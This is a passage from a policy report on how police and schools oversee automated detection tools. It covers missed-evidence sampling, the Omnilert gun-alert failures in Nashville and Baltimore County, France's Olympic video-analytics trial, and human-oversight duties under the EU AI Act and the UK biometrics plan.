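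The Home Office acknowledged that the viewing logs were an imperfect standard, since nobody knew for certain who appeared in the old footage. Sightings that both the officers and the software missed would be on neither list, but the overlap between the lists can give a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose the officers logged 60 sightings, the software found 50, and 30 were on both lists. The software found half of the officers' sightings. If the two methods missed sightings independently, the software also found about half of all sightings, so the total would be about 100. The two lists contain 80 different sightings, leaving about 20 that neither method found. The true number would probably be higher, because officers and software can both miss the same person in a dark part of the image.

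The plan also required cases with clear views of faces, which would have made the tool seem to work better than it would on ordinary footage. It is unclear whether the trial went ahead. When asked about facial recognition trials since 2020, West Midlands Police (2022) said it had none ongoing or planned, but it could already have finished one.

The College of Policing began evaluating object recognition in January 2026 with the consultancy Crest Advisory, and planned to finish in April. According to the College's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* (2026), the evaluators would study three forces that deliver the software in different ways. They would compare its benefits with its costs and the time it takes to load footage, examine its effect on operational outcomes, and write case studies of investigations. The published aims do not include counting missed events, although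 the evaluators might find some in the case studies. The College's project page had no results on 4 June 2026.

An evaluation that measures only time saved can favour the worse product. Suppose a recording contains ten relevant scenes. One product returns 40 clips that include nine of them, and another returns 15 clips that include six. The second product saves the officer more time because there are fewer clips to review, but it misses three more relevant scenes. To detect this difference, evaluators would need people to watch some of the footage in full.

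The College of Policing is running a separate study of AI tools that process, link and organise investigative data. Its *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) says most of the forces' own evaluations suggest productivity gains, but that police need more robust evidence of the tools' impact before adopting them more widely.

On 10 June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to test AI tools and spread them to all 43 forces in England and Wales. The College hosts the centre, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*, so it is helping to spread such tools while evaluating them. The Home Office says that up to ten forces will pilot AI in 2026–27 to help officers "triage, disclose and summarise" digital evidence, and that all forces will get the tools in 2027. If the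 pilots do not count missed material from the start, there will be little time to do so before the national rollout.

In Scotland, the Aberdeen pilot will end with an evaluation for police leaders and the Scottish Police Authority, who will consider using BriefCam nationally. According to Biometric Update's *Scottish police pilot BriefCam video analytics as lawmakers resist LFR legislation* (2026), a new steering group would then oversee its use under a policy on matching faces and objects. The pilot is small enough for police to check for things the software misses. They could choose some hours of footage at random, have two people watch it separately, and compare their notes with the software's results for the same searches.

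### Photographs on phones and computers

Police also have more photographs than they can examine. In 2022 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination, not counting those already in the system. It reported in *Police forces overwhelmed and ineffective when it comes to digital forensics* that some forces started examining devices within weeks of a crime being reported, while others took 18 months in a similar case. The count is too old to describe today's queue, but it shows why a filter appeals to police. When phones wait for a year or more, a fast search that misses some material may be much better than a careful examination that comes too late for the victim.

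Investigators can sort the photographs on a device in two main ways. The first uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If the code matches one on a list for known abuse images, the investigator knows what the file is without opening it. But the list covers only images that someone has already catalogued, and with the simplest kind of hash, even a small edit to a picture changes the code.

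The second way uses a classifier, which can find new images. Developers train a neural network on labelled examples until it can score a photograph for categories such as weapons, drugs or child abuse. Images that score above a threshold go to an examiner, and the software sets the rest aside. Choosing this threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing the match threshold in a face search.

Classifiers also spare staff some distress. In *Artificial Intelligence already working one million hours a year for police* (Knight, 2023), Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, said that software was searching hundreds of thousands of images for child abuse material, which teams had previously done by eye. He said the software was faster and meant staff did not have to look at much of the material.

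Taylor's account does not give the software's recall, which is the share of relevant images it selects. Recall corresponds to the true positive identification rate in a face search. Public recall figures for the classifiers police use on seized devices are hard to find, including for child abuse material. Even a good figure from a supplier's test would be only a rough guide to recall on a particular phone, because the suspect's pictures may be darker, smaller or of a kind that was rare in the test.

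A missed image of abuse can matter even when police already have enough evidence to convict, because it may show a child whom nobody has identified. According to Police Scotland, British forces can search for faces in the Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database. If a classifier has set a photograph aside, that search may never include the child's face.

### Sampling what the software set aside

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to sort large collections of documents before a trial. One of their checks is the elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software set aside as irrelevant and count how many are relevant. Police could do the same with photographs, and the result would apply to the device they are searching instead of a supplier's test collection.

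Suppose a suspect's devices contain 200,000 images. The software selects 5,000 and sets aside the other 195,000. Examiners find that 4,000 of the selected images are relevant. An examiner then checks a random sample of 1,500 set-aside images and finds that 3 of them, or 0.2%, are relevant. If the same share holds for all 195,000, the software missed about 390 relevant images. It found 4,000 out of an estimated 4,390, so its recall was about 91%.

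The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only three images. The 95% interval runs from about 80 to 1,140 missed images, or recall between 98% and 78%. If the software had missed more than 1,140 images, fewer than one sample in 40 would contain three or fewer relevant images, and if it had missed fewer than 80, a sample with three or more would be equally unlikely.

The software may have missed hundreds of relevant images even if a random sample of 1,500 contains none. If 390 of the 195,000 images were relevant, about one in 20 such samples would contain none of them. Finding no relevant images in the sample is therefore consistent with up to about 390 missed images at the usual 95% confidence level.

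A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. The last column of the table assumes that the examiner spends three seconds on each image.

| Images sampled | Relevant images found | Missed images, 95% range | Recall | Examiner's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | up to 390 | at least 91% | 1¼ hours |
| 1,500 | 3 | 80 to 1,140 | 78% to 98% | 1¼ hours |
| 6,000 | 12 | 200 to 680 | 85% to 95% | 5 hours |

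At the same speed, viewing all 195,000 images would take more than 160 hours, so even the larger sample takes little time by comparison. If the result is too poor, police can lower the classifier's threshold, review the extra images and draw a new sample from what remains. They can also start with the images that scored just below the threshold, which will probably turn up more missed images per hour, but only a random sample supports an estimate for the whole pile.

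Police can sample footage in the same way, though less efficiently. A recording of 800 hours contains 48,000 minutes. An officer could spend five hours watching 300 minutes chosen at random from those the software did not select. If the officer sees nothing relevant, up to 1% of the footage, or 480 minutes, could still contain something relevant, and a kidnapping case may depend on one of those minutes.

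### Decisive images, tired reviewers and disturbing material

An elusion test gives every relevant image equal weight. In the example, if the software missed only a single photograph of the place where a victim was held, recall would still round to 100%, and the photograph would have about one chance in 130 of appearing in the sample of 1,500. Police can use the test to detect that a classifier is working badly on a device, but it is a poor way to find one particular picture. To find that picture, an investigator needs other clues, such as the date of the offence, and should look through every image from that day, whether or not the software selected it.

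The estimate also depends on how accurately the examiner checks the sample. If the examiner recognises only three in four relevant images and finds three, the sample probably contained four. The estimate of missed images then rises from 390 to 520, and recall falls to about 88%. An examiner who instead wrongly marks one harmless image in every thousand would add one or two false finds to the three real ones, so about a third of the total would be wrong. A colleague can correct the false finds by reviewing only the marked images, but would have to view the whole sample again to find the relevant images that the examiner overlooked.

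When only 3 of 1,500 images are relevant, examiners are likely to overlook some of them, because the work is monotonous and relevant images are so rare. A supervisor could mix in images already known to be relevant and count how many the examiner finds, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with pictures of weapons.

In child abuse cases, this would expose staff to more distressing images. The sample adds only three abuse images to the 4,000 among those the software selected, so the basic test adds little to the distress of the work. Inserting 20 known images to test the examiner would add far more, and a second reviewer would have to see everything again. Police could insert harmless stand-ins instead, but an examiner's success with those may be a poor guide to their success with the real material. A force might reasonably accept a less certain estimate to show its staff fewer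 abuse images.

### Evidence that helps the defence

In England and Wales, investigators must follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as towards one. Prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably be thought to weaken their case or help the defence. Police cannot recognise such material in images that nobody has viewed because a tool filtered them out.

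Software can omit important evidence even when it works correctly. Suppose witnesses say that a man in a red jacket stabbed someone, and police suspect a man who owns one. They search the street's cameras for red jackets, and the software returns every clip that shows one, a recall of 100%. But it omits a clip that could clear the suspect, which shows a man in a grey coat hiding a knife, because no officer searched for grey coats. The same happens on a seized phone when a classifier flags only images of weapons and omits a holiday photograph that proves the owner was abroad.

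An elusion test has reviewers check a sample of the material that the tool set aside. It will catch missed evidence in the suspect's favour only if the reviewers know what would help the defence as well as the prosecution. A reviewer told to look for red jackets will count a man in a grey coat as irrelevant, even if he could help the defence. Before the test, police could ask the suspect's lawyer what to look for, such as another attacker, an earlier quarrel or the suspect at a bus stop two miles away.

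The defence can question a search only if it knows how police ran it. It needs the search terms, the filters and threshold, a list of any files the software could not read, and the result of any elusion test. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) also stresses the need to preserve the software version and audit logs. Police must also keep the material the software set aside, so that others can repeat the search with different terms. They cannot always give the defence a copy, since a complainant's phone may contain private photographs and nobody may hand out images of child abuse. An independent examiner could run the defence's searches and pass on only what is relevant.

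Some forces may not know where such records are. In January 2026 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) refused a request, mainly about audio and text, for information on how it records AI analysis of evidence, who reviews the results and what the defence receives. According to the PSNI's *AI-assisted evidence analysis* (2026), finding out whether the force held this information would require a manual search of all its case records. The records may exist in individual files, but if a supplier discovered that a version of its software had been missing relevant material, a force without a central list of the cases that used it would struggle to tell the affected defendants.

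## Camera alerts for guns and other events: US schools and the Paris Olympics

Someone who receives a gun alert from a school camera has minutes to act, whereas an officer searching recorded footage can try another description the next day. Without an alert, that person has no reason to act. Two American school districts used the same product, Omnilert, which missed a real gun in Nashville and raised a false alert in Baltimore County. During the 2024 Olympics, France tried similar software for several kinds of event and counted the false alerts, but seldom counted the events the software missed.

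### The gun that Omnilert missed

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a classmate dead in the cafeteria, wounded another and killed himself. The school district had installed Omnilert in all its schools in February 2024, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. The software is meant to detect guns in camera images and raise the alarm before anyone fires. The day after the shooting, a district spokesman told reporters that the software had not detected the pistol (Axios, *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*, 2025).

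The district said the attacker had been too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun had not been visible. Both may be right, but running the software on more cameras could solve only the problem of distance, because ordinary cameras cannot capture a pistol inside a jacket.

One of the survivors is suing Omnilert, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. The company blames the district's choice of cameras. It also argues that the system was "fully functional" because the same camera raised an alert when police arrived and drew their guns. That alert shows that the software was running and could recognise a gun held in plain view, but it is little evidence that the software could detect a pistol that was farther away or hidden. A count of correct detections would include the alert, even though it came too late to help anyone.

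It is unclear whether the district had told teachers which cameras ran the software, or how close and visible a gun had to be for the software to detect it. Omnilert promised to turn passive cameras into "early warning and active prevention systems", according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025). After the shooting, the director of schools said that no system captures everything a person may be carrying, a warning staff needed when the system was installed. The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added a second gun detection system.

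People discovered this silent omission only because the student fired the gun. When a student carries a gun past a camera and takes it home without firing it, nobody learns that the software missed it.

### The alert that reviewers had cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school system and the county police later published a timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

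| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review. |
| 7.05 to 7.06 pm | Three reviewers look at the alert and cancel it. |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
| 7.23 pm | The first police officer arrives. |

The reviewers were the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a school safety facilitator with the county police. Under the official procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

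Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal saw the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video, enlarged the picture and tried to contact safety staff. The cancellation came as another text message, which a person zooming in on a phone could easily overlook.

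Three people had rejected the alert, but it still became a report of an armed person. Police told a local television station that they had responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Allen said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (WMAR, *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). They searched him and found no weapon.

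Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. One of the three reviewers also worked with the police, so at least one person there knew about the cancellation 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The information apparently did not reach the precinct in time.

The principal made a commission error by acting on a wrong alert, but automation bias is not the most likely explanation. The principal looked at the footage, tried to consult the safety office and did not know that anyone had reached a decision. Waiting longer would have been hard to defend if the gun had been real. The police came even though the human reviewers had done their job within two minutes.

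Accounts differ on what caused the false alert. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other image problems made it look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects, not a person's race. This reasoning is weak because software that receives no information about race can still make more errors with some groups than with others, as Britain's national face search did. To check for bias, investigators would need to compare false alerts between groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

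### Making a cancellation reach everyone

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert and anyone they have told. A second text message works poorly because the first one stays on the phone and looks as urgent as before. A safer design would change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens the link sees "cancelled" across the picture, with the time and the name of the person who cancelled it. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

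An app cannot retract a telephone call, and the inspector general noted that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved. A police dispatcher could ask whether a report of a gun began with a camera alert, check the alert's status with the safety office and radio the answer to officers on their way.

The inspector general also asked the school system to review how many people receive alerts. If only the reviewers had seen this alert, the principal would have had nothing to report. But in a real attack, waiting for the reviewers would leave a principal a minute or two less to lock doors. Reviewers can also cancel a correct alert, as police operators did with some live face alerts in London. A principal who still sees a gun after a cancellation needs someone to call, and the school system now tells administrators to contact a senior safety official directly.

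Training can help, but the inspector general could not confirm that the principals had received any, because the school system provided no attendance logs. The school system says it retrained all administrators in November. Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Each principal sees only a fraction of these alerts and gets little practice, so a clear status on the screen is probably more reliable than remembered training.

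### The French trial

A French law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse live camera feeds at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software could flag situations but not identify people. The Paris police, the SNCF (the national railway), the RATP (which runs the Paris metro) and the city of Cannes took part in the trial, which used about 800 cameras in about 70 places between April and December 2024. A committee led by an independent chairman, Christian Vigouroux, assessed the trial in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (Comité d’évaluation, 2025).

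The participants tested alerts for eight types of event: people or vehicles in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction, overcrowding, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, firearms, fires and people who had fallen. The table gives the main counts. The RATP's figures cover the Olympics, the SNCF's cover 56 days of operation across six events, and the police figures cover the Paralympics.

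| Event and user | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area, RATP | 1,222 | 324 | 21% |
| Forbidden area, SNCF | 660 | 233 | 26% |
| Abandoned object, RATP | 42 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object, SNCF | 206 | 423 | 67% |
| Overcrowding, RATP | 305 | 41 | 12% |
| Overcrowding, police | 359 | 42 | 10% |
| Wrong direction, police | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire, police | 4 | 3 | 43% |
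| Crowd movement, police | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The software mistook benches, cleaning equipment, puddles and seated people for abandoned luggage. Fire detection confused flames with illuminated signs and the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. Before operations began, the Paris police stopped testing the detection of fallen people because the software could not tell a person from any object of similar size.

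Correct alerts were often useless too. For example, a maintenance worker on the track correctly triggers a forbidden-area alert, but nobody needs to respond. Of the RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, staff considered 14 worth passing on. The SNCF received 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects in the same period, 81 of them for cleaning equipment.

At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute around the clock, with one police officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. Nobody dealt with the remaining 11,000 or more, so officers could have missed a real emergency that the software had detected.

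At the RATP, staff in a separate room checked every alert and contacted the security control room only about those that seemed real, so the people who could send a team did not see the rest. A similar arrangement could have prevented the Kenwood call. The RATP did this because it was hard to fit more screens into the control room. The committee reports that the RATP halved its response time after an alert, so a first check need not make the response slow.

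### How France looked for missed events

To count missed events, people would have had to watch the same cameras and compare what they saw with the alerts. The committee asked several times for at least a sample of these comparisons, but only some participants made any, and only occasionally.

The SNCF compared the alerts with incident reports from its command post. It found no reported incident that the software should have detected on those cameras and dates. This is weak evidence, because the reports contain only incidents that somebody noticed. The RATP said that the software revealed many people on the tracks whom its staff would not otherwise have known about, so an intruder missed by both the staff and the software would probably not appear in any report.

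One of the SNCF's checks concerned crowding at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, which none of the cameras set up to detect overcrowding could have captured. The software did not miss anything in view of those cameras, but an operator relying on it would have had no warning. Nashville's school district gave much the same explanation for Antioch.

The Paris police carried out no such checks until the committee intervened. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, the software had detected two police patrols in a forbidden area. The committee asked whether other patrols had been there that day, and the police found that there had been none. The software had therefore missed no patrols, but two are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

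A lack of alerts could also result from the settings. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics. The SNCF reported that all its overcrowding alerts at the Games were correct, but there were only five. Users often set the density threshold high to avoid disturbing operators. These results do not show how many dangerous crowds the software would miss.

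The committee wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform or walking into a forbidden area, and see whether an alert followed. Staged events would have given a known number of targets, as volunteers do in tests of live face recognition.

### Telling users what the system cannot detect

Cannes was the only place that tested gun detection. Wintics, which supplied the software used in Paris, had decided that its product was not good enough at detecting guns. At the film festival, the Cannes software raised false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It also missed some guns carried by police officers, especially those held close to the body. The city could identify these misses because it knew the officers were armed.

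The results improved later in the year, after the city chose lower cameras and adjusted the settings. At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' guns and toy pistols, but still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. In all the Cannes events, only one alert led officers to check something on the spot, a blunt sword that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

A school could run its own test when the building is empty, after telling the police. Someone would carry a replica gun past each camera at several distances, in the hand, against the leg and partly covered, and record where the alerts stop. Staff could then have a map of the areas the software covers and a short list of what it misses. The French trial suggests adding darkness, heavy rain, crowds that hide people, and cameras knocked out of position to that list.

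The list should also tell staff what to do when there is no alert. A teacher who sees a gun, or hears from a pupil that someone has one, should call for help without waiting for the software to confirm it. Such a warning may work, since airport screeners who knew how many bombs their detector missed still found most of the bombs it did not mark. But staff cannot see a pistol inside a bag on a camera feed, however closely they look, so schools worried about hidden guns need another form of detection.

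### Operators' views and the extension to 2030

Operators were mostly favourable, although the number of useless alerts discouraged some in the early tests. Five of six SNCF video operators wanted the trial to continue. One said the false alerts did not bother him because he always understood what had caused them. An officer in Paris was more reserved, saying "it may be the future, not the present" (in translation).

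The RATP and the SNCF disagreed about how much the software should show. An alert named the type of event and the camera but did not mark anything in the picture, and operators sometimes struggled to find the cause. The RATP would have liked the software to mark it. The SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without the software's influence, which may reduce automation bias but takes longer.

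The committee concluded that the software had limited but real operational value. It led to very few interventions, partly because so many police were on duty during the Olympics. The RATP claimed 62 interventions based on alerts, but according to the committee these were cases that went to the control room, and only some led to action on the ground. The software was most useful for detecting people on railway tracks and in other forbidden areas. The committee left the decision on the trial's future to politicians.

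The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament extended it to the end of 2027, and the RIPOST law of 18 August 2026 extended it again to the end of 2030. The new law also allows the software at certain buildings open to the public that are particularly exposed to threats, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026).

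When the Senate debated the second extension in May, Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie objected that the software did not work for crowd movements or weapons and gave uneven results for abandoned objects (Public Sénat, *Loi « RIPOST »*). She had co-written a 2024 Senate report that called for a full assessment before any permanent use. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable and said it only assists human operators who have many screens to watch.

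The Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the law, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical summary by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. For places under permanent threat, the Council limited each authorisation to three months, though the authorities can renew it. In early October, lawyers were still waiting for the interior ministry's list of eligible buildings. Three months at one building would allow far more time for staged tests than most of the 2024 events did, since several lasted only a day or two.

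## Human oversight as a legal duty in the EU and Britain

In the French trial, a person judged every alert before anyone responded. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some police tools, and the British government relies on human oversight to defend face recognition. The rules in both places deal mostly with what officers do after the software identifies someone.

### Which police tools the AI Act covers

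The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others that it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Searching custody photographs for a face from CCTV fits this definition. Software that finds a red jacket in recorded footage or raises an alert about a gun is not itself listed, although it could fall under another entry, for example if police use it to profile suspects. The duties described below may therefore not apply to many filters and event detectors.

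Live face recognition in public places has stricter rules. Since February 2025, police may use it only to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes.

The Act also bans anyone from building a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The ban matters in Germany, where police may search only their own databases but the interior ministry has drafted laws to let them search the internet too. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), by the Bundestag's research services, discusses an expert opinion written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The opinion concluded that police could not search the internet in practice without building a database, and three other experts agreed on the main technical points. Police could instead run a new search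 of selected websites for each request, but the results would be much worse. A blank result would be poor evidence that the person's picture is not online.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including police face searches, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The 2024 text also gave public authorities, including police, until August 2030 to adapt systems already in use, unless the design changes significantly first.

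### What the manufacturer and the police each have to do

The Act divides its duties between the provider, usually the company that makes the software, and the deployer, here the police force that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

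Under Article 26, the force has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

Evidence suggests that a warning on the screen and a page in the manual, which a provider might use to meet the awareness duty, may not change an operator's decisions. Fysh and Bindemann's students knew that some of the computer's labels were wrong and still followed them, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias. The duty to explain the system's limits may be more useful, because an operator who knows that the search misses one culprit in ten has a reason to try another picture after a blank result.

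### Two people for every identification

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars police from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The provider must build this check into the system or specify how the force should carry it out.

The Act does not expressly require blind review. In the Mayfield case, John Massey compared the fingerprints himself, but he already knew his colleague's conclusion, and a force could argue that a check like his is "separate". Even two people who work blind can be misled by the same lookalike, so the second reviewer catches fewer errors than one might hope.

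The two-verifier rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where requiring two verifiers is disproportionate under EU or national law. This could exempt much of policing from the rule. A legislator could defend the exception for live alerts, because the person may disappear into a crowd while a second operator looks. It is harder to defend for a search of custody photographs after a burglary, because the second check can wait until the next morning. The exception does not require a government to produce evidence that one reviewer is enough.

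### Decisions based "solely" on a match

Article 26(10) covers face searches after the event. To search for someone who is already a suspect or has been convicted, police must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They do not need authorisation to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence, so a typical search with a face from a shop's CCTV would probably be exempt.

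The same paragraph forbids police from relying solely on the system's output for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. An arrest would presumably count as such a decision, but the meaning of "solely" is less clear. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws and other policy documents and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions. He argues that, if these laws are read literally, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction.

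The arrest of Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. If a visual check is enough, the same arrest in an EU country would comply with Article 26(10), even though the officers had only rechecked a resemblance the software found. If courts require evidence beyond the resemblance, the clause would protect suspects much as Detroit's rules do.

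Thames Valley Police also acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest. Choudhury is claiming damages from that force and from Hampshire Constabulary, which made the arrest.

### When the search returns nothing

Suppose police search for a burglar whose custody photograph is in the database, but the software leaves it out of the results. There is then no identification for two people to verify and no suspect to protect from a hasty arrest. The table shows how the main duties would apply in this case.

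| Duty | Who must act | After a wrong match | After a missed match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | Could make the reviewer more careful | Could discourage trust in a blank result |
| Verification by two people (Article 14) | Provider and police | Applies unless the law exempts police | Does not apply |
| No adverse decision based solely on output (Article 26) | Police | Applies, but "solely" is unclear | Gives no protection |
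| Record of each use in the police file (Article 26) | Police | Applies | Applies, but does not reveal the miss |
| Automatic log (Article 12) | Provider builds it, police keep it | Must include the probe image | Need not include the probe image |
| Declared accuracy (Article 15) | Provider | Helps if it covers false matches | Helps if it covers missed ones |

The log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the result. It must also include the input data that led to a match, but the minimum requirements do not mention input that led to none. This protects privacy when police use live cameras, because nearly every unmatched face belongs to an innocent passer-by. But an auditor checking whether searches of custody photographs missed a culprit needs the unmatched images most. Police will often have these images in the case file, so they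 could repeat the unsuccessful searches with newer software, but the logging duty does not require them to.

The accuracy duty in Article 15 comes closest to addressing the case of the missed burglar. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions, along with the measures they used. If a provider declared the true positive identification rate, police would know how often to expect a miss. However, Article 15 does not require that measure, and a provider could advertise a low false match rate more prominently.

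A declared rate also comes from the provider's test, whereas police may use worse cameras or a different threshold. The instructions must describe foreseeable conditions that affect accuracy, so they should cover both. A force would still have to test its own system to learn how many people the system misses. The two tests of the Corsight software gave very different results, which suggests how much conditions can matter.

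### The British plan

The AI Act does not apply in Britain. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office acknowledges that the present rules are hard to follow. To understand why police may use live face recognition on a street in Croydon, a resident would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's own policies and assessments.

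Oversight is also split among several bodies. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* lists the Forensic Science Regulator, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the Information Commissioner, police and crime commissioners, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the police inspectorate and the College of Policing.

The consultation received 13,845 submissions. Many respondents thought police should use face recognition only when they could show a need and less intrusive methods would not work, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Liberty, a human rights group, asked for a law inspired by the EU's, with a limited list of legitimate purposes and independent authorisation.

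The government published its plan on 4 November 2026. A new law would require police use of face recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) explains "based on intelligence" as meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A statutory code of practice would set standards for all forces. The framework would also apply to other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), although the consultation had proposed covering only law enforcement.

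A single watchdog would take over and expand the existing oversight roles. Biometric Update describes it as having the power to pause deployments, but the Home Office announcement refers to enforcement action in "extreme cases" that might lead to a court injunction against a force. With the power to pause, the watchdog could stop the cameras at once. If it needed an injunction, it would first have to persuade a judge, and software that was misidentifying people every day could stay in use in the meantime. Essex Police paused their use of the cameras voluntarily.

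The plan depends on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet laid before Parliament on 17 November 2026. That day, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, who would judge whether a technology works, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached".

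### What independent testing would find

Under the plan, independent testers would have to examine police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. Whether these tests would reveal missed matches depends on how the Bill defines bias. At its strictest threshold, the Cognitec algorithm returned no wrong faces for any group but missed far more Black men than Asian men. A test that compared only false matches would have shown no bias.

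Comparing results across groups is not enough either, because software that missed half the wanted people in every group would show no bias. The Bill would have to require tests of accuracy as well as equality, ideally with the cameras and thresholds that police use.

The law may also leave some tools out. The consultation asked whether it should cover object recognition, and gave the example of searching hundreds of hours of CCTV for someone in a particular jacket. It also asked about "inferential" software, such as a camera that sends an alert when somebody repeatedly paces a known suicide hotspot. If the final law covers only biometrics, police could adopt these tools without following its testing rules, even though missing a clip or a suicide attempt can be as serious as missing a face.

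On 25 November 2026, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether police technologies are delivering their intended benefits. Arrest totals will not show this. The government credits cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in about six months, but does not say how many wanted people passed them unnoticed. Arrests can also be hard to attribute to the technology. Suffolk police reported four arrests during three live deployments in August 2026, two of them at a deployment where the software had raised no alerts.

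### The Information Commissioner's audits

Data protection law already lets a regulator examine police governance. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, summarises audits of five forces: Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester, and South Wales and Gwent (counted as one). All had agreed to take part, and an audit of the Metropolitan Police was to follow later that year.

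The forces generally had a documented lawful basis for using face recognition and a procedure for reporting data breaches. In live deployments, they were careful to use only the data they needed. Compliance was generally better for live cameras than for searches after a crime. Live cameras attract more public attention, which may have encouraged forces to improve their rules.

The failings relate more closely to human oversight. The auditors wanted clearer senior responsibility and better training, so that staff understood their roles. Forces also needed better records of what personal information they used and whom they shared it with. They had to make sure that images for searches after a crime came from appropriate sources and were not kept too long, check that their systems were accurate, and reduce the risk of bias. The Information Commissioner's Office made 107 recommendations, and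 the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

If a police force cannot show that its system is accurate, it cannot tell operators how far to trust it. The audits therefore give reason to doubt the promise that a trained person will catch the software's mistakes, although they examined data protection governance and did not measure how many wrong matches reviewers accept. An accuracy check could include missed matches, but data protection law exists mainly to protect the people whose information police hold, so its auditors have less reason to investigate missed matches than false ones.

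### Green's case against relying on human oversight

When the Home Office announced its plan, it quoted Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomed "a real police officer making the final decision a human one". Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments should stop relying on such reassurances.

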